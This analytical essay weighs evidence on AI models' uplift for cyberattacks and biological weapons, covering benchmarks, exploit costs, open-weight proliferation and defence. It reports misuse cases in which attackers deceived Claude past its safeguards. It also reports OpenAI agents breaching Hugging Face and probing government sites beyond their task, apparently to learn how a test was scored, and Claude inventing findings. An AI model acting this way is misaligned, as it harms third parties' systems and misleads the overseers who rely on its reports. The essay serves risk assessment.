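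OpenAI's benchmark scores are similarly open to argument. At the model's launch, OpenAI announced a score of 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Part of the gap may arise because training data can include more discussion of older flaws than of recent ones. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do on a newly discovered flaw, and it is still a high success rate for an attack that can be repeated on many targets.

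### Do attackers need any of this?

These results may not change much, because the models do best on weak and vulnerable networks, which criminals already know how to break into. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* covers the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in internet-facing software, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or remote-access services. Attackers who already have a working password have little need for a zero-day. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, says AI has exposed gaps left by years of neglect, including a failure to adopt basic protections.

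A good test score also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. The UK government, which has tried frontier models in its own cyber defence, warns that "evaluation in synthetic environments gives a limited understanding of real-world use". Its warning is about defenders, but attackers also have to deal with messy systems that weren't built for testing.

The sceptics are right about how most attacks begin, but the 88% figure describes only how intruders get in. Once inside, an intruder still has to explore the network, gain higher privileges and find something worth stealing, which is skilled work that can take days. The ranges test this later work but not initial access. That omission is less reassuring than it first appears, because criminals already have cheap ways to get in. Somebody who buys a stolen password could, in principle, hand the rest of the job to a model.

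A model can now link the stages of an attack without a person. Attackers have long had software that automates single tasks, such as scanning for exposed machines, but someone had to read the results and decide what to do next. A model that completes 31 of 32 steps still needs an expert for the last one, so the attack can go no faster than that expert. An expert who takes 20 hours to attack a network like The Last Ones could attack about two a week, while one person could simultaneously run many copies of a model that completes all 32 steps without help.

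Booz Allen claims that a leading model can already carry out every stage of an attack alone against a real network, not just a simulated one. The firm sells cyber services to governments and uses the result to argue for faster American investment, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The firm also argues, more plausibly, that the danger depends on the whole system, including the tools and software around the model. A test of the model by itself may therefore understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

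The NCSC makes a more modest forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). It expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale, but thinks AI is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. More attacks of a familiar kind could still do a lot of damage, particularly to organisations that have escaped so far only because no skilled attacker had time to target them.

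These tests provide less evidence about novices. Professional evaluators prepared the Zero Energy runs, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI says that real attackers would also have to get past a frontier model's safeguards, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team. An experienced criminal may already know how to do much of that, but a beginner would have to learn it or find a model that can do it, and the published range results do not yet show that any model can.

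## What have real attackers and real incidents shown?

AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do on a simulated network, but not whether attackers use models or how well they do against real victims. Cases of deliberate misuse show what attackers can achieve with a model despite its developer's safeguards. Break-ins by AI agents that go beyond their task show what models can do against live systems, but involve no attacker. Official tests on real systems could show what models can do under known conditions if governments published the results.

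### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of misuse. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into networks. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

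The attackers chose the targets, connected copies of Claude to mostly ordinary, freely available security tools, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Claude then explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people had to step in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve an attack on a weakness Claude had found.

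If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. Anthropic's example of a data theft suggests a larger multiple for that stage. Claude worked for two to six hours while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing its findings, so one person could supervise about 20 such thefts at once. In practice the gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check everything. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, and it claimed to have passwords that did not work.

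The fact that Claude did most of the work also doesn't show that it supplied most of the skill. Somebody had to build the system that coordinated the copies of Claude, and Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professional. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" mount attacks on this scale, but the GTG-1002 case is evidence of how much a model can add to what a skilled team can do.

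Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as the company claimed, but they had little evidence to check. Anthropic did not name the victims, and its report contains none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders use to verify such an account or look for the same intruder. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not show the calculation. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

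If "a handful" means four, the group breached about 13% of its targets, but nobody outside the group knows how many it would have breached without Claude. The campaign is good evidence that a model can do much of the labour in a real intrusion, but without that comparison it is poor evidence of uplift.

### More attackers in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Four of its cases illustrate the range:

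| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Reported results |
|---|---|
| A Russian espionage operation | More than 20 organisations targeted, email records taken from at least eight |
| A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted, students' personal data taken from an education company |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company |
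| One French-speaking activist | At least four websites breached, about 140,000 records taken from a political campaign platform |

Outsiders can check more of this than they could in 2025. Anthropic published technical indicators for several of the operations, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026.

Some of the attacks were fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An organisation that reviews its security alerts once a day could miss a three-hour attack.

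Anthropic's cases support a weaker claim than its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of the undergraduates had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and the activist had built a custom scanning tool. These people had far fewer resources than a state intelligence service, but they were not novices. They fit the description of small, skilled groups that can attempt something larger with a model's help. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so they can't show how often an ordinary criminal succeeds with a model.

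All of these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable lines. The known cases of misuse therefore involved weaker models than the strongest ones tested, and no attacker known to Anthropic has yet matched results such as Mythos Preview's on AISI's ranges.

### Pathogen research on Claude

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, from places where Anthropic does not offer it, to pursue research that could help with a biological weapon but could also lead to a vaccine or a drug. The company believes that no other private firm had previously published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform.

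Dustin Volz covered the report in The New York Times under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts, but its filters stopped much less of the work than "blocked" suggests.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research planned at a military research institute. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic later found that the research had continued and that Claude had given editorial help with the results. In another case, filters on stronger models limited a researcher to two weak ones, which Anthropic thinks helped mainly with clerical data analysis and planning.

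The other three projects went ahead largely unhindered. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on a dangerous family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filter let it through because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. The other two projects, on toxins, met little interference because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these projects were new research with mostly medical aims.

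Four of the five projects had some link to a state, through a military institute, a state-associated laboratory or a government research programme. These links are weak evidence of a weapons programme, since governments fund much ordinary biology. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

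Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether the gain-of-function research "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", but the published evidence doesn't establish that they were.

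These users were trained scientists, and at least some of them apparently had laboratories and live viruses, so their work provides almost no evidence about whether a model could turn a novice into a weapon-maker. An expert who gets a grant application from a model in an hour saves days or weeks, but could have written it anyway. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. The cases do show that some scientists in state-linked research will hide who and where they are to use these models, and that a developer often can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project by reading the requests.

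### Armed groups and physical weapons

Unlike the scientists who used Claude, Boko Haram clearly wants to kill people. The Nigerian insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years. A study by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, reports that both Boko Haram factions have used AI chatbots in combat operations. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* dates the study to 10 July 2026.

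Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria in 2025 and 2026. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices. Former commanders said that foreign Islamic State fighters introduced the tools from about 2023, bringing laptops and paid subscriptions, and that both factions later set up dedicated AI units. ADF Magazine reports that commanders asked a chatbot how to cross the trenches around military bases, which had stalled their attacks.

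The study relies on what interviewees remembered and were willing to say. Juelich could not corroborate several of the claims, and she had no chat logs, account records or forensic evidence. She cautions that she can't tell whether AI made the group measurably more effective, only that former members believed it had. They were last involved in the group in 2024, so they were describing models much weaker than today's. If their accounts are accurate, the safeguards of that period failed against people with plainly violent aims.

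In the study, Boko Haram apparently had the patience to work with a model for months, and trained its members to do it. This matters to the argument about motive, because sceptics can reasonably doubt that violent people would be so patient. But Boko Haram was an organisation with foreign instructors, so the case is a poor guide to what a lone novice would do. The reported uses were also conventional, as Olvera's point about easier options would suggest.

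Anthropic's September report describes a better-documented example of a model helping with a physical weapon. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude at once to write guidance software for a rocket, then fired the rocket in a field test. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon in service.

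This resembles the technical support that Amodei fears in biology. But the rocket builders already had hardware and relevant expertise, and a failed launch is much easier to notice than a failed culture.

### Live systems without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities at the time. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article on biological risk, reports that the models hacked Hugging Face autonomously. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

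METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The agents got into Hugging Face even though it had staff and real users, which the simulated companies in AISI's cyber ranges lacked. They also chose the target themselves, whereas in GTG-1002's campaign people chose the targets and approved each major step. After July 2026, it is harder to argue from that campaign that attacks generally require human judgement.

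It is less clear what an ordinary attacker could have done, because OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers, in numbers that a small criminal group might not be able to afford. Hugging Face also noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Breaking in unnoticed, or staying in for months as spies try to do, would require skill at evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor in Irregular's tests of that skill.

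OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer, looking for a way in, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). This is much weaker evidence of ability than the Hugging Face breach, where the agents got in. No attacker directed the agents in either case, so neither is an example of deliberate misuse.

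A government's deliberate tests of its own systems would be more informative than accidents, because the testers could record what access a model started with and who was defending the systems. The public has no such results for classified systems. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner passed on a second-hand account concerning AI and classified systems, but it remains unconfirmed and some experts doubted it. Even a confirmed account would be hard to interpret without details of the model's starting access and the defenders.

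### Why is there no biological case?

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

How much comfort this gives depends on how many cases there would be if the claim were true. Bleek's list of non-state attempts has only two entries, Aum Shinrikyo's programme and the anthrax letters. Counting from 1990, when Aum began spraying, that is two in about 36 years. At the same rate, the expected number in any two years is

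2 × (2/36) ≈ 0.11.

Suppose that language models have multiplied the rate of attempts by *k* over the past two years. If attempts occur independently, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−0.11*k*). That chance is about 90% with no increase (*k* = 1) and about 33% with a tenfold increase. It falls below 5% only if the rate has risen about 27-fold or more. Two years without an attempt are therefore good evidence against an increase that large, but they hardly help to distinguish a tenfold increase from none.

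The calculation also assumes that every attempt becomes known at the time, but Aum's attempts did not. If only half of all attempts came to light within the period, a tenfold increase would still leave none on record about 57% of the time. In a New York Times analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says nobody knows how many people tried and failed, how many the authorities stopped, and how many gave up because the work was too hard.

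Preparation also takes time. A small group might need much less than the five years spent at Stepnogorsk, but a group that began when models first became useful could still be preparing.

Developers may also have stopped some attempts. When a filter or ban makes someone give up, the absence of an attack from the public record is due to the safeguard, not to a weakness in the model. A prevented attack is therefore not evidence against Amodei's conditional forecast, and it supports the forecast only if a developer can show that the person would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's five cases fall far short of showing this.

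Experts looking at the same empty record disagree about the biological risk ahead. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to Enikos. A RAND report's lead author told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". But Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Financial Times that a large biological incident was possible within the next year. In the same article, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists do not agree on the level of risk.

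More testing can only partly settle the matter. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told the Financial Times that researchers cannot test the whole process because they can't have someone build a biological weapon. Cyber researchers can run a complete attack on a simulated network and compare it with hundreds of real intrusions. Biology researchers have to combine tests of separate steps with the record of two known attempts, neither of which involved a language model.

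## How cheap are these abilities, and how fast do they spread?

The number of people who could attempt an attack with a model's help depends on what the model costs to run and whether they can get one that will carry out their requests. The evidence on cost is much better for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because researchers can record the cost of each attempt to break into a program.

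How cheap an ability is depends on the average cost per success, *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *p* is its chance of success. In a test, this is the total spending divided by the number of successes. Even if the price per attempt is low, the cost per success can be high if few attempts succeed.

### What a working exploit costs

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 known flaws in real software, each with an input that triggered it. The agents had two hours per flaw to write an exploit that let them run unauthorized commands. The last column of the table shows the cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of successes.

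| Model | Cost per attempt | Successes out of 898 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | 7 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | 4 | $1,435 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | 12 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 15 | $1,303 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 54 | $423 |
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 120 | $259 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most of any model per attempt but the least per working exploit. On average, $1,000 would buy about four working exploits from GPT-5.5 and less than one from GLM-5.1, even though each GLM-5.1 attempt cost less than a fifth as much.

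A real attacker would pay more, because the researchers had turned off the standard protections built into the software. When they turned them back on and repeated the tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, its successes fell from 120 to 21. If attempts cost the same and no other task became solvable, each success would cost about $1,480. OpenAI had also lifted its usual filters for the study. With the filters on and the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits.

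A developer cannot impose such filters on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, built software that coordinates several copies of an open-weight model on the same benchmark. With GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.AI, it produced 157 exploits at an average of $20.91 per case. They compared this with published results for GPT-5.5, which had produced 129 exploits at $35.43 per case in longer runs than those in the table. Spread over the 869 tasks in the comparison, the costs per success are

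GLM-5.3: $20.91 × 869 / 157 ≈ $116

GPT-5.5: $35.43 × 869 / 129 ≈ $239.

But the GLM-5.3 system had attempted only 485 tasks, which security experts on the team had selected. The $116 figure includes the other 384 as failures. Counting only the attempted tasks gives about $65, but the selection may have lowered that figure. The cost over all 869 tasks is probably between the two. Either way, a downloadable model with good supporting software produced exploits more cheaply than GPT-5.5 did.

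The supporting software made a large difference. The older GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 tasks with a general-purpose coding tool, and 79 of 225 with the new software. In a test of GLM-5.3 on 40 tasks, removing the security knowledge that the team had written into the software cut successes from 30 to 24 and raised the cost by 85%. The low price therefore depended partly on skilled people's work. But they have to do that work only once, and software is as easy to copy as a model.

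### A cheap attempt that never finishes

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the cost of attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

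GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about seven months older. AISI does not report a complete attack by GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the $1.19 cost per attempt cannot be converted into a cost per success.

More attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding on each one. A thousand attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1,190, but if one of the remaining steps is beyond the model, none of them would complete the attack. The tests can't show whether this is the case, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 10% or 20%.

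A model that only occasionally succeeds can still be cheaper than a human expert if each attempt costs little. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, so that the 20-hour attack costs $2,000. A model that costs $85 per attempt is cheaper if it succeeds more than 4.3% of the time. At $1.19 per attempt, it needs to succeed only about once in 1,700 attempts. A small improvement in skill could therefore take a model from never completing the attack to completing it for far less than an expert would charge.

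This comparison assumes that a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the tokens, which is true only on a network without defenders. On a defended network, an attacker whose attempt fails can also lose the stolen password or hidden access that made it possible.

### Price per token and price per task

Developers charge by the token, but an attacker cares about the price of a finished task. The two can differ widely, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. AISI compared the costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

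| Comparison | Older closed model, per task | Newer open-weight model, per task | Price ratio per task | Price ratio per 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token, but only 45 times cheaper per completed task, which suggests it used about 60% more tokens per task. GLM-5.2 apparently used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, so its cost advantage was larger per task than per token. These token estimates are rough because the price also depends on the mix of tokens a model reads and writes.

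The table also gives some idea of how fast prices fall. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out about five months after Opus 4.5, so a 45-fold fall would mean that the price of these tasks halved roughly every four weeks. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, which would mean a halving every three months. These two rates are too different to establish a trend. They are also based on different companies' advertised prices, and AISI, which ran the open-weight models through other providers, warns that the true computing costs may vary. Both comparisons still show that the price of a task models can already do well falls substantially within months.

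The price of the most advanced skills has not fallen in the same way. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $147 per task on the exploit benchmark and solved 293 of the 869 tasks. That is about $436 per success, nearly twice as much as for GPT-5.5. Most of the extra money went on harder problems. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 164 more exploits than GPT-5.5 for about $97,000 more, or roughly $590 for each additional one. Attackers may therefore pay more than before for the latest abilities, even though last year's abilities get cheaper every few months.

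### How abilities reach more people

A model's abilities can spread beyond its developer's control when a rival releases an open-weight model with the same abilities, or when someone steals the model.

AISI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the cyber ranges, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range results are weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges.

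AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. At least one open-weight model has since matched GPT-5.5 on the exploit benchmark. GLM-5.3, using a general-purpose coding tool, solved 130 of the 869 tasks, one more than GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind the best models and still fall further behind in ability, if progress speeds up. When the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months, they could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model 4 to 7 months behind could. If the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days, as in AISI's later analysis, the same lag makes that 2.5 to 9 times as long. But open-weight models keep improving, and an attacker with a weakly defended target may not need the best model.

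Rivals catch up quickly because they mostly know how to build the leading models. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025) notes that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was writing just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. He argued that Anthropic had no secret technique, so others would soon match the model, and one of them might let anyone download its version. He acknowledged that release dates are an imperfect guide, because OpenAI may have had o1 for months before announcing it, and another company might already have had an unannounced model as capable as Opus 4.

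His forecast has held up on written tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models on a set of questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All of them scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the reference score of 31% for human experts. This is evidence that the knowledge has spread, but not that the ability to make a weapon has.

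Most of a model's safeguards no longer apply once people download it. The developer can't monitor the copies, ban an account or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect, but AISI says that people who have the model's parameters can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's own tests, the safeguards of the open-weight models were hardly an obstacle.

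A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Reflection AI's model, Beam, has about 501 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most users would have to rent computing power, and the company renting it to them could in principle notice what they were doing.

Theft would eliminate the lag, because a thief could run a frontier model without its developer's filters from the first day. According to Adler, Anthropic said its security for Claude Opus 4 could stop many would-be thieves but not all. A stolen model might not spread widely, since a government that stole one might prefer to keep it to itself. But if a thief published the model, everyone would have access to an open-weight frontier model.

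### Proliferation by default

The online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* bases an argument it calls "proliferation by default" on falling prices and easy copying. The argument's premises are that AI can help design cheap and highly lethal weapons and that the price of the necessary AI will keep falling. If both are true, the means of mass destruction will spread to many more people unless governments act first.

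According to the essay, biological and cyber weapons could become cheap even if nobody builds an AI for weapons. Medical researchers might want a model that can modify viruses, chemical companies might want one that finds cheap substitutes for expensive compounds, and security firms might want one that breaks into their clients' networks. Each of these models could also help an attacker, and once somebody steals, sells or publishes it, its developer can no longer decide who uses it.

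The essay distinguishes weapons whose main cost is expertise from weapons whose main cost is materials. Even with free expert advice, someone building a nuclear weapon would still face the enormous cost of enriching uranium. Cyber weapons are at the other extreme because they consist almost entirely of expertise. The essay puts biological weapons near the cyber end, arguing that even non-state groups could afford a working laboratory and a first sample of an agent.

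The second premise is well supported for abilities models already have. Better algorithms alone would lower prices. At the rate of improvement Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves each year, falling to about 3% of its original level in five years.

The first premise is much stronger for cyber weapons than for biological ones. For the biological case, the essay relies on Aum Shinrikyo, whose weapons it says would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal" with better technical assistance. A good adviser might well have told the cult that its bacteria were harmless, but could not have supplied a better strain. People who can afford a laboratory may also be unable to use it, as most of the novices in the wet-lab trial were, even with help from a leading model.

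### Is a model safe to release if similar ones are already out?

Developers who publish their models often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning and concludes that releasing a new model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so withholding a second, equally capable model would not protect anyone from the first.

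Reflection AI used this argument for Beam, its first open-weight model. It rated the model's risk as "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and for loss of control. It defines "Limited" to mean that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, and does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models.

Part of the evidence was a small trial with 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help only from their assigned model. An expert then graded the plans against 14 criteria.

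The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But only three people scored above zero, two of the ten with Kimi K3 and one of the ten with Beam, which is as even as a split of three people can be. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The trial therefore gives almost no evidence that either model is safer than the other, as Reflection AI largely concedes when it says that the result is not statistically significant.

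Reflection AI nevertheless concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial can't show this because it had no group working without a model. The average score is also a poor measure of the danger. If one novice in ten could produce a good plan with Kimi K3, a thousand malicious novices would produce a hundred good plans, even though the typical novice produced nothing useful. The one high score may have been luck or the work of an unusually able participant, and nobody tested whether the plan would work in a laboratory. We could learn more from a larger trial with a comparison group.

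The evidence on Beam's cyber abilities came from 50 capture-the-flag tasks. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy tasks, about half of the medium ones and not the single expert one, a result similar to those of other open-weight models. Reflection AI ran Beam with its ordinary software and acknowledges that better software could raise the score substantially, though it does not think this would change the rating. GLM-5.2 did far better on exploits when it had specialised software, which is a reason to doubt that the rating would stay the same.

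A model can also add risk without being more skilled than its rivals. Reflection AI advertises that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class use. If two models succeed equally often and one needs a third of the computing power, its cost per success is about a third as high. A model with a lower total score may also solve tasks that a stronger one misses. In the exploit tests by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks than Mythos Preview, but 29 of them were tasks that Mythos Preview had missed. An attacker who can try several models can therefore complete more tasks than with any one of them alone.

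Beam refused 64.6% of requests on a test of high-risk biological requests, while ten of the other twelve open-weight models refused 35.9% or less. This would make Beam less useful to an attacker who used it as released, but not to one who had removed its refusals.

### When every release raises the baseline

Small increases in risk can accumulate across model releases, even if developers correctly assess the marginal risk of each one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that each new model raises the risk by 10% over the best one already available, and that every developer considers a 10% increase too small to matter. After twelve releases, the risk is 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times what it was at the start.

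This objection applies less to Beam than to a model that leads the field. Kimi K3 beat Beam on most of the biological tests, so a developer comparing its own model with the best one available will probably use Kimi K3, or something newer, whether or not Beam exists. But the argument for releasing Beam assumes that Kimi K3 is already available, without addressing whether releasing Kimi K3 was safe. To catch a gradual increase in risk, somebody also has to compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, or with a limit on the total risk society will accept. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that the total risk need not keep rising if defences also improve.

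The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm a model will do later, because other people can train it further in ways that weaken its protections, or give it new tools. It therefore recommends new tests after any material change. A developer can do this for its own versions but can't test every version that other people make.

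### What cheap computing changes in each field

The effect of falling prices on an attacker depends on what else the attacker has to pay for. Let *m* be the cost of the model for one attempt and *r* the cost of everything else. The cost per success is then

(*m* + *r*) / *p*.

In a cyberattack, *m* can be most of the cost. Suppose a break-in uses $80 of computing and $20 of other things, such as a stolen password and rented servers. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the break-in costs $28 instead of $100. Real attackers also have to find targets, turn the break-in into money and avoid arrest, and the exploit tests don't include these steps. But attackers can spread some of these costs over thousands of attempts.

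In biology, *r* is much larger. RAND's low figure for recreating a dangerous virus in a university laboratory is $100,000. If an attempt cost that much and also used $1,000 of computing power, a free model would reduce the total by only about 1%. A model that tripled *p* would cut the cost per success by two-thirds, whatever the model cost.

Cheaper tokens therefore do very little to make biological weapons cheap. It matters more whether models become skilled enough to raise the chance of success, and whether people who want such weapons can get a model that will help them. Open-weight releases could matter a great deal in biology because someone refused by a commercial model can turn to one whose refusals are easy to remove. That person would still need a laboratory, materials and enough skill to use them. Adler accepts that materials may be a tighter limit than people believed, but thinks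 it would be unwise to count on that.

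## Can defences keep pace?

Falling prices and open-weight releases give attackers an advantage only if defences don't improve as fast. In computer security, defenders can use the same models as attackers, and sometimes get them first. Biological defence depends more on DNA suppliers, border officials, hospitals and vaccine makers, and better language models speed up their work less.

### Who has to search harder?

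A software maker can search its own code before anyone attacks it, and one fix protects everybody who installs it. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw, so the maker has to find nearly all of them.

Suppose that a program has 20 serious flaws. Its maker finds and fixes 90% of them, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw that remains. If each search is independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

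1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the maker fixes 99% of the flaws, the chance falls to about 10%. In practice, two sides using similar models will probably find many of the same flaws, so whoever searches first has the advantage.

The writer Drew Breunig took AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview as a sign that security would become a contest of spending. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes his rule that defenders must "spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them". "Proof of work" is a term from cryptocurrency, where a cheat would need more computing power than all the honest participants combined.

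In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, Withers (2025) had already explained why defenders might lose such a contest. The most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power to run. Defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while an attacker can afford it for the one that looks most promising.

Whether Breunig's rule is affordable depends on how many defenders share the bill. If an organisation relies on *n* programs, a thorough search of each costs *C*, and *m* organisations split the cost, each pays

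*n* × *C* / *m*.

An organisation that uses 1,000 programs would pay $10 million to search them all at $10,000 each, while an attacker could search just one for $10,000. If 2,000 organisations used the same programs and shared the cost, each would pay $5,000, half as much as the attacker.

Defenders can share much of the work of securing open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Willison argues that such code becomes more valuable because all its users benefit from the tokens used to secure it. OpenAI cites an estimate that open source underpins 70% to 90% of modern software. A company has to do more of the work alone when securing its own code and network configuration. Sharing code also carries a risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular program before defenders do can use it against everyone who runs that program.

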